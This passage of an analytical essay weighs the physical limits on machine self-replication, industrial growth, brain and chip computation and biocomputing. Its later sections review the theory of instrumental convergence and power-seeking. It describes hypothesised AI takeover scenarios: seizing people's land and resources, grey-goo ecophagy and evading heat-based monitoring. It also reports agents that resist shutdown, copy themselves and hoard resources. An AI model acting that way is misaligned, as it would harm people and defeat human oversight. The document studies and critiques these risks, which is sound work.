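Transport slows growth too, because new machines need fresh material and old ones get in the way. If a ball of machines doubles in mass every 1,000 seconds, its edge has to advance through solid rock at 2.3 metres per second when its radius is 10 kilometres. If the edge can move only at a fixed speed, the mass grows with the cube of time instead of exponentially. Starting in many places would delay this slowdown. Freitas calculates that replicators moving at 10 metres per second would need about a month to cover the Earth from one site,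 but only 40 minutes from a million evenly spaced sites.

Scarce elements are the other obstacle. If a machine contains 8 per cent sulphur and its surroundings contain 0.2 per cent, it has to process 40 kilograms of material for each kilogram of the copy it builds. Freitas compared three of Drexler's designs with the composition of living things and the Earth's crust, and found that a shortage of sulphur could make copying take 19 to 41 times as long. A shortage of nitrogen could make it take up to 19 times as long, and a shortage of fluorine up to 26 times. A designer could replace many of these elements with more common ones. The planet's shortage of carbon would be harder to avoid, since the designs are 20 to 58 per cent carbon.

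A population of machines may also stop growing because real replicators wear out and because their owners would eventually want them to make something else, as Freitas and Merkle (2004) point out in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*.

### Freitas's limit on consuming the biosphere

Plants and animals are a much better target for a replicator than rock, because they supply carbon and energy. Drexler warned in the 1980s that tough artificial "bacteria" could reduce the biosphere to dust in days, a danger later called grey goo. Freitas named it "ecophagy", the eating of an ecosystem, and was among the first to quantify it. Computer scientist Hal Finney had several criticisms of Freitas's paper, but thanked him in *Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000) for bringing hard numbers to a debate that had mostly lacked them.

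Freitas finds that, if heat were not a limit, replicators would use up the carbon in Earth's living things in about two hours. He starts with one 70-million-atom assembler and assumes that the number of assemblers grows by a factor of e (2.72) every 100 seconds. Living things have a total mass of about 5 × 10^15 kilograms, of which 23 per cent is carbon.

He then calculates how slowly the last doubling must go to keep the planet below a chosen temperature. At 100 megajoules per kilogram, he obtains these times:

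| Surface temperature | Minimum time for the last doubling |
|---|---|
| 285 K, about 4 K of warming | 20 months |
| 300 K | 4 months |
| 373 K, boiling water | 12 days |
| 500 K, paper and wood begin to burn | 3 days |

Hotter replicators would destroy the biomass they feed on. With a maximum temperature of 300 kelvin, replicators would have to slow down after consuming only 0.001 per cent of the biosphere, 17 doublings before they had consumed all of it. Freitas concludes that monitoring could detect fast replicators by their heat in time for defenders to respond.

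The 20-month estimate is less certain than it looks. The table uses 100 megajoules for every kilogram of living matter, or 5 × 10^23 joules in total. But Drexler's figure was for each kilogram of finished product, and the last doubling would produce only about 6 × 10^14 kilograms of new replicators, releasing slightly more than one-ninth as much heat. Freitas also calculates that all the heat-limited doublings together take twice as long as the last one, which lengthens the estimate. With both changes, a run that warmed the planet by 4 kelvin would take between four and five months.

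McCluskey (2000), in *New paper on Grey Goo problem*, questioned whether heat would hold the replicators back. By Freitas's figures, the sea and the top kilometre of land could absorb the full 5 × 10^23 joules while warming by about 0.05 kelvin, if the heat spread evenly. Freitas argues in his paper, however, that the heat would stay where the replicators were working, because more than 99.9 per cent of living matter is on land and still air insulates it well. A planned operation could pump heat into the sea, but it would need large pipes and pumps, so it could no longer consist only of microscopic machines.

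Freitas also thought such replicators were very unlikely to arise by accident, because they would need a long, deliberate design effort. His defence works best against an accident or a small group of attackers. Detecting the replicators' heat would help little if they belonged to an AI that could already defeat whoever responded.

### Robots and ordinary factories

Computer production could expand rapidly before molecular manufacturing exists, because robots could use steel, concrete and existing chemistry to build factories that made more robots. *The Industrial Explosion*, a Forethought research note by Davidson and Hadshar (2025), divides this growth into three stages. First, AI directs human workers and raises their output perhaps tenfold. Next, robots replace the workers and start building more robots. In the last stage, the machines shrink towards the molecular scale.

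Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways how long the first doubling of the robot stock would take. American manufacturers produce about half the value of their buildings and equipment each year, so if they made only more buildings and equipment, their capital would double in about two years. AI management might shorten this to a year or less. Alternatively, a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and works day and night might do work worth $240,000 a year, which would pay for another robot in five months. Having to build new factories would lengthen this, and cheaper design and management would shorten it, so they again arrive at about a year. The world's stock of robots last took six years to double.

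They expect growth to speed up as manufacturers gain experience. In related industries, costs have usually halved after output doubled one to five times, and halving the cost of a robot would roughly halve the doubling time. If the first doubling takes a year and the doubling time halves after every three doublings, the first three take three years, the next three take eighteen months, and so on. However many doublings there are, they take less than six years in total.

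Doubling times cannot keep shrinking indefinitely. In Davidson and Hadshar's most aggressive calculation, robots double in less than a second, a result that comes from extending trends too far. They use living things as a more sensible guide. Fruit flies can double in days and rats in about six weeks. If robots could never double faster than rats, growing from 100,000 robots to the 10^14 that they think the Earth could power would take nearly eight years instead of six.

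The physicist Damon Binder has checked these estimates against detailed data. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he argues that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, from the series behind the article, calculates which mix of industries could reproduce itself fastest with today's methods, using American records of what 398 industries buy from one another and how much equipment they own. If people consumed part of the output, doubling might take two years. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* estimates that removing offices, building less durable machines, and reviving older methods that used more labour and less equipment could reduce the doubling time to between four and eight months.

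Energy is the slowest part of this economy to reproduce. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* designs a solar panel made of plastic film that weighs 100 grams per square metre and lasts only a year. With batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines included, the system would take about ten days to generate as much energy as was used to build it. Once the calculation includes the factories that make it and the delays between them, energy supply could double every ten days to a month, though the rest of the economy might not keep up. At about 100 terawatts, five times the world's present energy use, the design would exhaust known reserves of caesium and iodine. Other designs might avoid caesium, and factories could extract iodine from seawater.

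Advanced nanotechnology would still have to store energy overnight and carry it over long distances, which keeps the doubling time at weeks. Binder cannot rule out a doubling time of several days if the nanotechnology did everything locally.

| Route | Doubling time | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest bacteria | 15–20 minutes | measured |
| Drexler's molecular factory | about 17 minutes | calculation, no device |
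| Solar energy system built for fast copying | 10 days to a month | estimate, energy supply only |
| Automated industry, best known methods | 4–8 months | estimate |
| Automated industry, today's methods | about a year | estimate |
| World stock of robots, latest doubling | 6 years | measured |

All the estimates assume machines that can do every physical job, and no such machines exist yet. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates 2025 production of humanoid robots at about 16,000, doubling every six months. The supply of precision gears for their joints would currently limit production to about 500,000 a year. Some readers of Binder's series expect advanced chips to be a worse bottleneck, because their supply chain is long and complicated. Binder replies that chips are a small part of the equipment involved. A note introducing an interview with Binder, *How Fast Is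 Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), says his work shows that such growth is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

If ordinary industry kept doubling its energy use, it would reach the planet's energy limit without molecular machines. Humanity's present energy use is about 13 doublings below the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. Those doublings would take about 13 years at one a year, or about six months at one every two weeks.

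## Human bodies as power sources or processors

An automated industry growing toward the planet's energy limit would begin on a planet with more than eight billion people. In the 1999 film *The Matrix*, machines that have defeated humanity keep people alive in pods and use them as batteries. According to a persistent rumour, the humans in an early version of the story were processors instead. Simple energy accounting rules out using people as batteries, but using them as processors is harder to dismiss because a brain does a great deal of computing on about 20 watts.

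### Body heat and food

A character in the film claims that a human body produces "over 25,000 BTUs of body heat", without giving a period of time. A BTU, or British thermal unit, is 1,055 joules. Over a day, that would average 305 watts, slightly more than a person gives off while walking. Wheeler (2017), in *Why are Humans used as Batteries (a power source) in the Matrix?*, cites a more realistic 6,000 to 10,000 BTU a day, or 73 to 122 watts. OpenStax's physics textbook, in *Energy Conversion in Humans*, gives similar measurements of 83 watts for a sleeping adult and 120 watts for one sitting at rest.

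The world's 8.3 billion people release 100 watts of heat each, or 0.83 terawatts in total, about 4 per cent of the world's energy use. Very little of this could become electricity, because a body is only slightly warmer than its surroundings. Even an ideal heat engine running between skin at 306 kelvin and a room at 293 kelvin could turn only 4.2 per cent of the heat into work. One person could supply at most about 4 watts, and all of humanity 35 gigawatts, less than the world's data centres drew in 2025.

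All of this heat comes from food. In OpenStax's example, a person eats 12,000 kilojoules a day, an average of 139 watts. A power station that burned the same food at 40 per cent efficiency would produce 56 watts of electricity, compared with 6 watts from a perfect heat engine on the person's skin.

Growing the food loses even more energy. According to Lloyd and Reilly (2025), in *Natural Intelligence*, photosynthesis captures 1 to 3 per cent of sunlight as chemical energy. About 180 watts of sunlight reach the average square metre of ground, which gives these yields:

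| Use of one square metre | Average yield |
|---|---|
| Solar panel, 20 per cent efficient | 36 W of electricity |
| Crops | 1.8–5.4 W of chemical energy |
| Body heat of people who eat the crops | at most 0.08–0.23 W of electricity |

The panel supplies roughly 160 to 470 times as much electricity as the people could. The actual ratio would be higher because people cannot eat stalks and roots.

In the film, people have blocked out the sunlight, which rules out crops as well as solar panels. The machines would need another source of power to make food, and the film gives them "a form of fusion", which could run the machines directly. Wheeler accepts that people are poor power sources and suggests a legal motive instead. The machines' law requires deleting anything without a purpose, and serving as a battery gives people a purpose.

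A machine could also burn a body once for its stored energy. A 76-kilogram man with 15 kilograms of fat holds about 585 megajoules in the fat and perhaps 200 more in protein, which together equal the energy in 17 kilograms of petrol. Raising him took about twenty years and 60,000 megajoules of food, so burning him would recover little more than 1 per cent of the food energy. If everyone alive stored as much as he does, the total would equal the sunlight that the Earth absorbs in about a minute. All living people together make up about one ten-trillionth of the Earth's mass.

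### How much a brain computes

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts to estimate how many FLOP per second would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software. His main method adds up the computation needed to model the brain's parts. With Lloyd and Reilly's round figures of 10^11 neurons, ten firings per second and 1,000 synapses per neuron (the junctions through which neurons signal to one another), the brain would handle 10^15 synaptic signals per second, or 10^15 FLOP per second at one FLOP per signal. Slower firing would lower the figure, and a more detailed model of each synapse would raise it.

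Carlsmith finds 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second plausible by this method. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough to match the brain, and gives less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 is needed. He also looked at artificial systems that do similar work to the retina or the visual cortex, and scaled them up to the whole brain. He trusts this method less, because it is unclear how fully those systems reproduce what the tissue does.

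Heat sets a rough upper limit on how much a brain can compute. At body temperature, 20 watts is enough for at most 7 × 10^21 bit erasures per second, so if every FLOP erased at least one bit, a brain could not perform more FLOPs per second than that. Carlsmith does not consider this argument airtight, and a FLOP can in principle erase far less than one bit, as in the multiplication of large matrices.

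### Brains and chips compared

The table uses Carlsmith's central figure for the brain. For the chip, it uses NVIDIA's Rubin processor doing 8-bit arithmetic and counts the processor's share of the data centre's power. The per-kilogram figure is based on the graphics processor that Katz and Kotler cite and counts only the mass of the silicon.

| | Brain | AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per second | 10^15 | 1.8 × 10^16 |
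| Power | 20 W | 2,500 W |
| FLOP per joule | 5 × 10^13 | 7 × 10^12 |
| FLOP per second per kilogram | 7 × 10^14 | 2 × 10^18 |
| Steps per second in one part | up to 1,000 | about 10^9 |
| Signal speed | up to 100 m/s | about 1.5 × 10^8 m/s |

On these figures, the brain does about seven times as much computing per joule as the chip, but the uncertainty is much larger than a factor of seven. If 10^13 FLOP per second is enough to match a brain, the chip is 14 times as efficient, and if it takes 10^17, the brain is about 700 times as efficient.

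A living brain also needs a body, and together they use the 139 watts in a person's food. At 10^15 FLOP per second, that gives 7 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, the same as the data centre. A solar panel supplies 7 to 20 times as much energy as crops on the same land, so chips would do 7 to 20 times as much computation per square metre as brains.

The chip performs better by weight, even counting its power supply and cooling. A Rubin processor's performance per kilogram would fall to the brain's if its supporting equipment weighed 25 kilograms, and to that of a whole 76-kilogram person if the equipment weighed 1.3 tonnes.

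In *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell attributes the brain's slowness to its energy budget. He calculates that a brain of the same design would use about 10 kilowatts if it ran a thousand times faster, and 10 megawatts at a million times faster. The brain instead spends its energy on a large, slow memory, which it still runs efficiently. Its synapses both store and process information, so the stored values don't have to move. Cannell estimates that a chip would use 3,000 joules to read 10^15 bits of connection strengths once from memory 3 centimetres away, or 300 kilowatts to do so 100 times a second. A brain sends only its neurons' signals over such distances, and there are about 10,000 times fewer of these than connections.

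Chips can reduce this energy use by fetching each value from memory once for many copies of the same network. Holding 10^15 bits would take more than 400 Rubin processors with 288 gigabytes of fast memory each, and together they could run thousands of copies of one brain-sized network this way. Simulating thousands of different people would lose this saving, because each person has different memories. Chips that imitate neurons do not solve the problem yet. *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids* cites projections that they would need kilowatts to megawatts at the complexity of the human cortex.

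A human brain's 10^15 FLOP per second are available only for what the brain already does, such as seeing, moving and talking, so a machine could not use most of this capacity for other computation. A person multiplying numbers by hand manages far less than one FLOP per second, and nobody knows how to load a new program into a person's synapses.

### Is the brain close to physical limits?

Yudkowsky has claimed that the brain is about six orders of magnitude less efficient than thermodynamics allows. Cannell thinks it is within about one order of magnitude of the limit for its size. If Cannell is right, engineers could not build hardware much more efficient than a brain, and a human-level AI would have little room to improve its hardware.

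Cannell argues that a reliable bit needs about 1 electronvolt, some fifty times Landauer's minimum of about 0.02 electronvolts at room temperature. He treats a wire as a row of tiles a nanometre long, each of which uses this much energy to pass a bit to the next. On this model, the brain's wiring needs about 1 watt. He models a synapse as an analogue multiplier, which represents a number by a quantity of charge. For 8-bit precision, it needs about 100,000 charged particles to keep random variation from blurring the result. Synapses add 0.1 to 1 watt, so the total is within about a factor of ten of what the brain uses.

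*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* argues that physics requires none of these losses. A machine can recover most of the energy that represents a bit, so a reliable bit need not release 50 times Landauer's minimum. Moving a bit requires no minimum energy either, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data without using any. A digital circuit could in principle multiply two 8-bit numbers using 0.32 electronvolts, while Cannell's analogue method uses about 6,000. Cannell replied that he had meant conventional computers, which erase bits as they compute, and agreed that he should have said so more consistently.

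The critic's figure of 0.32 electronvolts is for a reversible circuit that erases only its 16 input bits, and no commercial chip works that way. But Cannell's rule for wires fails even for conventional hardware. *Brain Efficiency* led to a prize contest, and one winner tested the rule on an ordinary 100-metre coaxial cable. With 1 watt of input, the cable could carry about 160 billion bits per second and would lose roughly 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, while Cannell's rule gives at least 10. Another winner, Steven Byrnes, pointed out that the voltage along a short wire on a chip rises everywhere at almost the same time, so the wire does not copy a bit from tile to tile. In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, the organizer, who had once given a talk on Cannell's ideas, reports becoming "much more skeptical" but still finding many of the design trade-offs sensible.

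At 10^15 FLOP per second, the brain uses 2 × 10^-14 joules per FLOP. That is about 700,000 times the minimum if a FLOP erases ten bits, and about 1,000 times the minimum if it takes 100 fast, reliable gates. Yudkowsky's figure of six orders of magnitude is therefore near the top of the range. Cannell may be right that evolution made good use of slow, wet, low-voltage parts, but he does not show that an engineer with other materials would face the same limit.

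### Counting chemical reactions as computation

Estimates of computing by living things can be very large because they count far more than nerve signals. Lloyd and Reilly count each useful making or breaking of a chemical bond as a "bio-op". They divide the 10^14 to 10^15 watts that photosynthesis captures by the energy of such bonds to get 10^33 to 10^35 bio-ops per second for all life on Earth. The total over life's history is 10^50 to 10^52 bio-ops.

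Earlier in 2025, Philip Kurian had published very different limits on computation over life's history. His lower figure is about ten orders of magnitude below Lloyd and Reilly's. It is based on counting flashes of light that networks of molecules in cells may emit together. His upper figure is eight to ten orders above theirs because he assumes that living things compute with their entire mass-energy. Kurian and his co-authors apply a similar optical argument to a slime mould in *Morphological computational capacity of Physarum polycephalum* (2025). They call that limit "predicted and prospective" because nobody has yet observed the effect in the slime mould's fibres.

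Lloyd and Reilly also claim that one person performs 10^20 to 10^22 bio-ops per second, as many operations as all the world's computers. Their own inputs give a lower range of 6 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^20 per second, with 1 to 10 per cent of the body's 100 watts going into bio-ops of 0.1 to 1 electronvolt each. The AI chips installed by early 2026 could perform thousands of times as many elementary operations.

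Estimates of how much computation living things perform are a poor guide to how useful that computation would be. *Life's Energy and Information* reports an older estimate of 10^35 bits per second for the biosphere, which assumes that living things use only about kT of energy per bit, and warns that such results depend on what counts as a calculation. The reactions in a liver cell, for example, keep the liver working but cannot run a search or train a model.

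### Computers made of living neurons

A machine could use human neurons without the rest of the body by growing them separately. The Australian company Cortical Labs sells the CL1, a device in which human neurons grown from stem cells live on an array of electrodes that stimulates them and records their signals. In March 2026 the company opened a site in Melbourne with 120 units. The Next Web's *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating* reports that a 20-unit rack followed in Singapore in August. Each unit draws about 25 watts, but the announcement gave no figure for how much work the rack does with that power.

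The neurons use almost none of those 25 watts, which mostly power the pumps, heating, gas supply and electronics. *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks* (Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues, 2026) reports that a CL1 holds about 800,000 neurons, while Information Age gives only 200,000. Even with the larger number, the device uses over 100,000 times as much power per neuron as a brain.

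Schottlender and colleagues used one culture of neurons to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They shrank each image to 16 pixels, turned the pixels into electrical pulses, and trained a conventional program to read the culture's response. They gave the neurons a brief, regular stimulus after a correct answer and a slower, four-second one after a wrong answer. The best session reached 95.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 91.9 per cent before feedback. With four digits, accuracy fell to 50.6 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. A session of 1,000 images lasted about three hours, so each image used about 270 joules, enough for a Rubin data centre to perform 2 × 10^15 FLOP.

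Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026) ran a larger trial, reported in *Embodied Neurocomputation*, to test whether cultures can learn. They connected 26 cultures to a simulated grid of 36 squares. The neurons received a signal indicating whether food lay ahead of an agent, to its left or to its right, and their activity moved the agent forward or turned it. After about 1,300 combinations of settings and 4,000 hours, the researchers found 12 combinations that consistently produced learning. Cultures with these settings outscored a deep Q-network, a standard learning program, given the same number of practice moves.

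That is evidence that neurons can learn from little experience, but the contest favored them. The trials lasted at most 150 moves, and such programs usually need many more. The task was also simple enough for a programmer to solve with three rules: go forward, turn left or turn right as the signal indicates. Neurons on the CL1 have also learned to play the video game *Doom*, though Cortical Labs' chief scientist compares them to a beginner who has never seen a computer.

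Cultures also die, and nobody can copy what they have learned. Cortical Labs advertises lifetimes of up to six months, although its founder told Information Age that some cells had lived for 500 days. The small balls of brain tissue used by the Swiss company FinalSpark last about 100 days on average, according to Scientific American. In Spichak (2026), *Biocomputing*, the researcher Thomas Hartung says training a capable system might take years, much as it does for a person. FinalSpark's co-founder Fred Jordan sees training as the biggest obstacle, but predicts that within ten years biocomputers will be far more useful than quantum computers are today. Bloomberg's *Human Brain Cells Run New Data Centers in Singapore, Melbourne* (2026) puts the technology "years or decades away from challenging mainstream technology".

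### When people would be useful to a machine

An AI without robots would need people to run its laboratories, mines and factories. The first stage of industrial growth that Davidson and Hadshar describe relies on human workers for this reason. Humanoid robots are still scarce, while billions of people already have manual and mental skills. Those skills would be worth far more to an AI than human muscle power. A labourer who delivers 75 watts for eight hours does 0.6 kilowatt-hours of work, which an electric motor can do for a few cents.

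This usefulness would decline as robots and AI learned to do each job more cheaply. People might keep an advantage for longest in work that is hard to automate or that depends on knowledge nobody has written down. Once machines could do everything people do, building chips would be a better way for them to get more computing than using human brains. A brain does an impressive amount of computing for its 20 watts, but it is slow, takes twenty years to train and can't be copied.

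If such a machine displaced people, it would gain much more from their land than from their bodies. Cropland covers about 16 million square kilometres. Solar panels over all of it would supply almost 600 terawatts at 36 watts per square metre. That is more than 16,000 times the electricity that perfect heat engines could generate from the heat leaving the skin of everyone alive.

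## Whether almost any goal is served by more computation

Taking people's land would help a machine only if it wanted more power or computing than it already had. The argument that almost any goal would make it want more has three premises:

1. More computation helps an agent plan, predict, design things and defend itself.
2. Most final goals are easier to achieve with better plans, predictions, designs and defences.
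3. Machines can turn matter and energy into computation.

If all three are true, an agent with almost any final goal has a reason to acquire matter and energy. Other reasons may outweigh this one, so what the agent does depends on how much the extra computing helps, what the agent must give up to get it, and what else the agent wants.

### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's thesis

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) illustrates the argument with a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. The robot needs processors to search for good moves, and he warns that unless its designers take special care, it will resist attempts to turn it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources "without regard for anyone else's safety". In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) names four basic resources that help with almost all goals: space, time, matter and free energy (energy available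 to do work).

Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives", meaning that a system will act on them unless something counteracts them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, finds the word misleading because it suggests a psychological urge. He points out that people have good reasons to file their tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain intermediate goals would improve an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology, and more resources. With more computing power, a superintelligence could run faster or for longer, or create simulated people. It could use other resources for backups and defences.

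Decision theory gives the first premise some support. It measures the value of information by how much it improves the expected result of the best decision. Suppose exactly one of two drug designs works, and a machine gives the first a 60 per cent chance. A perfect simulation would raise the machine's chance of choosing correctly to 100 per cent. If the machine were already 99.9 per cent sure, the same simulation would add only 0.1 percentage points. In such models the value of information is never negative, because an agent can ignore what it learns, but it is zero if no decision would change.

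Bostrom adds that thinking uses resources, so an agent may sometimes prefer to do less of it. For example, a sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

Computing also competes with other uses of the same resources. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes a "resource balance principle", under which an agent divides its resources so that a little more would be equally useful in every part of the system. Suppose a project's output is √(C × R), where C is spending on computers and R is spending on robots. With a budget of 100, an even split gives an output of 50, while spending 90 on computers and 10 on robots gives 30. If the budget doubled, the agent would buy twice as many computers, but it would still spend half the money on robots.

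### Computing as a means and as an end

Some goals include computing itself. An agent that wants to calculate as many digits of pi or run as many simulated minds as possible can always use another computer. If simulating a mind takes 10^15 FLOP per second, a machine with fast, reliable gates could run 6 × 10^18 minds on the sunlight that the Earth absorbs, or about 700 million for each living person, and twice as many with twice the power.

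For other goals, computing is useful only if it improves the result, and its returns can fall quickly. The table compares several tasks, and its last column uses the 8 × 10^37-fold gap between the operations the Earth's mass-energy would allow and the erasures its sunlight could power.

| Task | With twice the operations | With 8 × 10^37 times the operations |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every setting of a row of switches | 1 more switch | 126 more switches |
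| Looking ahead in chess, with 35 choices per turn | 0.2 turns further | 25 turns further |
| Estimating an average from random samples | error 29% smaller | 19 more correct digits |
| Simulating air on a three-dimensional grid | spacing 16% smaller | spacing 3 billion times smaller |
| Running separate simulated minds | twice as many | 8 × 10^37 times as many |

In the first two tasks, each additional switch doubles the work, and each additional turn in chess multiplies it by 35. The error of a random sample shrinks only with the square root of its size. Halving the spacing of the air grid takes sixteen times the work, because it requires eight times as many cells and twice as many time steps.

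Even when returns to computation grow slowly, more computation can still matter if the answer requires slightly more than is available. Encryption keys are commonly 256 bits long. At one operation per trial, a machine at the mass-energy limit could try every such key in 36 seconds, while the sunlight machine would need about 9 × 10^31 years. An agent that had to break one would place enormous value on the 38 orders of magnitude of extra speed.

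A better method can sometimes achieve more than all that hardware. Suppose each switch decides whether to include a number in a sum, and the machine must find a combination with a given total. Trying every combination of n numbers takes 2^n trials. The machine could instead divide the list in half, calculate every possible total for each half, and look for two that add up to the target, which takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps. Even at a thousand operations per step, the sunlight machine could handle about 340 numbers in 4.5 billion years. The mass-energy machine could handle only 307 by trying everything. (The simplest version would need more memory than the Earth has atoms, but another version stores only about 2^(n/4) totals at a time.)

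Omohundro expects agents to look for better algorithms early, since they only have to find each one once and can benefit from it indefinitely. A machine might therefore gain more from research than from covering another continent with computers, although research also uses computing.

### When a tiny gain justifies a large cost

Low returns do not always stop an agent from acquiring more resources. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use spare resources to check that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. It could then check again, and each check would make success slightly more likely.

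Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the batch of paperclips is wrong, and each inspection has a 90 per cent chance of finding and correcting any remaining error. After five inspections, the chance of failure is one in ten million. A sixth would reduce it by 9 × 10^-8. If that inspection required a planet full of computers, an agent that cared only about the paperclips would still want to build them, as long as building them added less than 9 × 10^-8 to the risk. The planet's inhabitants would not matter to the agent unless its goal included them.

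In general, an agent that maximizes expected utility spends a resource when

(gain in probability of success) × (value of success) > (value of the resource in its next best use).

If the resource has no other use, the right-hand side is zero and any gain is enough. Bostrom states this condition, saying that his agent keeps checking only if checking has no relevant cost and no other action has a higher expected utility.

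That condition is hard to meet. Even a one-in-a-million chance that people would notice the construction and destroy the paperclips would outweigh the benefit of the sixth inspection. More checking also cannot correct a mistake that all the checks share, such as a wrong definition of a paperclip. The example shows that a modest goal does not guarantee modest behaviour, but an agent that is already almost certain of success has very little to gain by taking risks.

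Bostrom thinks mature technology would let a civilization collect additional resources with very little effort. Once it can build a spaceship that copies itself, the copies from a single successful launch could eventually reach a large part of the observable universe. Collecting more resources could then be worthwhile even if each contributed very little.

### A theorem about taking resources

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turns the argument into a mathematical model. The model divides the universe into regions, and an agent chooses actions in each one. The agent's resources determine which actions it can take. Its utility is the sum of the values it assigns to the regions' final states, and it chooses the plan with the highest total.

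Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" as a series of actions in one region that returns everything it borrows and produces something extra. For example, building solar panels takes energy, but the panels eventually supply more than that. Suppose an agent is indifferent to what happens in a region where it could have a cheap lunch. They prove that if the extra resources would let the agent achieve a better result elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal plan extracts resources from that region.

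The proof starts with any plan that leaves the region alone. Adding the cheap lunch to that plan does not lower the region's value, because the agent is indifferent to the region, and the addition makes a better result possible elsewhere. The original plan was therefore not optimal.

A further theorem covers agents that care a little about a region's state. Let Δu be the most that this state can change the agent's utility. The agent will still extract the region's resources if they raise its utility from other regions by more than Δu. Suppose it can reach a utility of 100 in the other regions without them and 110 with them. The agent takes the resources if Δu is 5, but the theorem does not determine what it does if Δu is 20.

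An agent that cares about a region does not necessarily protect the people in it. In a toy version of the model, each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible. It can permanently destroy a bit to get one unit of energy, which it can use to flip another bit. If there are enough 0s elsewhere, the agent destroys all or all but one of the bits in any region it does not care about. In a region it does care about, it leaves at most one 0 and destroys the rest or turns them into 1s. In both cases, inhabitants who prefer some other pattern do not get it.

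Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the theorem to answer Frank Tipler, who argued that resources are so plentiful that powerful machines would leave people alone. They reply that an agent could take the resources elsewhere and the Earth's as well. It would spare the Earth only if exploiting it used more resources than it yielded.

The theorem supports the claim that agents want resources in general, but not that they want computers to think with, because the agent in the model already finds the best plan without any computing. Benson-Tilsen and Soares leave agents with limited thinking power to future work, and suggest that modeling them might reveal a general incentive to acquire computing. The first premise therefore still rests on informal reasoning.

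### What Turner and colleagues prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked what most goals would favour in a given environment. Each environment has a finite number of states, and each action moves the agent from one state to another, possibly with some randomness. A goal is represented by a reward function, which assigns a number to each state. The agent follows an optimal policy, a rule for choosing actions that earns the greatest possible total reward. A reward one step later counts γ times as much, where γ is between 0 and 1.

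They define the power of a state s as

(1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)],

where R(s) is the reward for being in s now and V(s) is the greatest total reward the agent can earn starting there. The average is over many possible reward functions, so power measures how well the state serves a range of goals.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number from 0 to 1. A shut-down agent must stay in its current state, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can choose among n states and stay in the best one has power n/(n + 1). Under these assumptions, more options always help, but the gains soon become tiny. A second option raises the agent's power from 0.5 to 0.67, while going from 100 options to 101 adds only about 0.0001.

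Turner and colleagues' main results do not depend on this choice of random rewards. They take any reward function and rearrange its rewards among the states in every possible way. If one action leads to a set of options that includes a copy of another action's options, then, under conditions they specify, the first action is optimal for at least as many of these rearrangements as the second.

For example, if an agent can end up in four states, one of which is shutdown, and each has a different reward, there are 24 ways to assign the rewards. Only 6 give shutdown the highest, so an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward avoids shutdown in three-quarters of the arrangements. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) proves this three-quarters figure for one of the original environments, for which the first paper had shown only that the share was at least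 half. With many more possible end states, the share could be far higher. In the video game Pac-Man, perhaps one reward function in a million would make dying immediately the best choice.

These theorems are about keeping options open. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also give an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. Their results cover only optimal policies, and an agent with an optimal policy needs no extra computing to work out what to do, so their model has the same gap as Benson-Tilsen and Soares's.

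### Gallow's and Thorstad's objections

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used instrumental convergence to argue that the default outcome of creating a superintelligence is an existential catastrophe. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow tests this argument by imagining an agent with randomly chosen desires. He concludes that the odds of such an agent choosing to acquire resources or improve its thinking are no better than even. If it faces a single choice, it is as likely to prefer the outcome with fewer resources as the one with more.

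An obvious reply is that resources are useful because they help with later choices, which a single choice leaves out. When Gallow considers a series of choices, he finds a bias towards keeping more options open. A spare computer usually adds options, because its owner can leave it switched off. Gallow doubts that disempowering humanity would add options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with. The bias therefore gives some support to acquiring computers, but much less to taking a planet from its inhabitants.

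Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that people too quickly infer what an agent would do from what would help it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An argument for catastrophe has to show that many agents would seek power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity, not just that power is useful.

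Training can lead an agent to pursue resources excessively. Thorstad cites experiments from 2022 in which an agent learned to open chests with keys. In places with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent, trained to harvest trees, cut them so fast in new surroundings that it caused deforestation. He regards such examples as weak evidence about advanced AI because many involve very simple systems, while language models understand much more about what people want. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it said no and gave moral reasons.

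This exchange is not strong evidence either, because a model's actions may not match its answers about how it would act. In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares says that chatbots give sensible answers about how to treat someone who shows signs of psychosis, but sometimes encourage such a person's delusions in practice.

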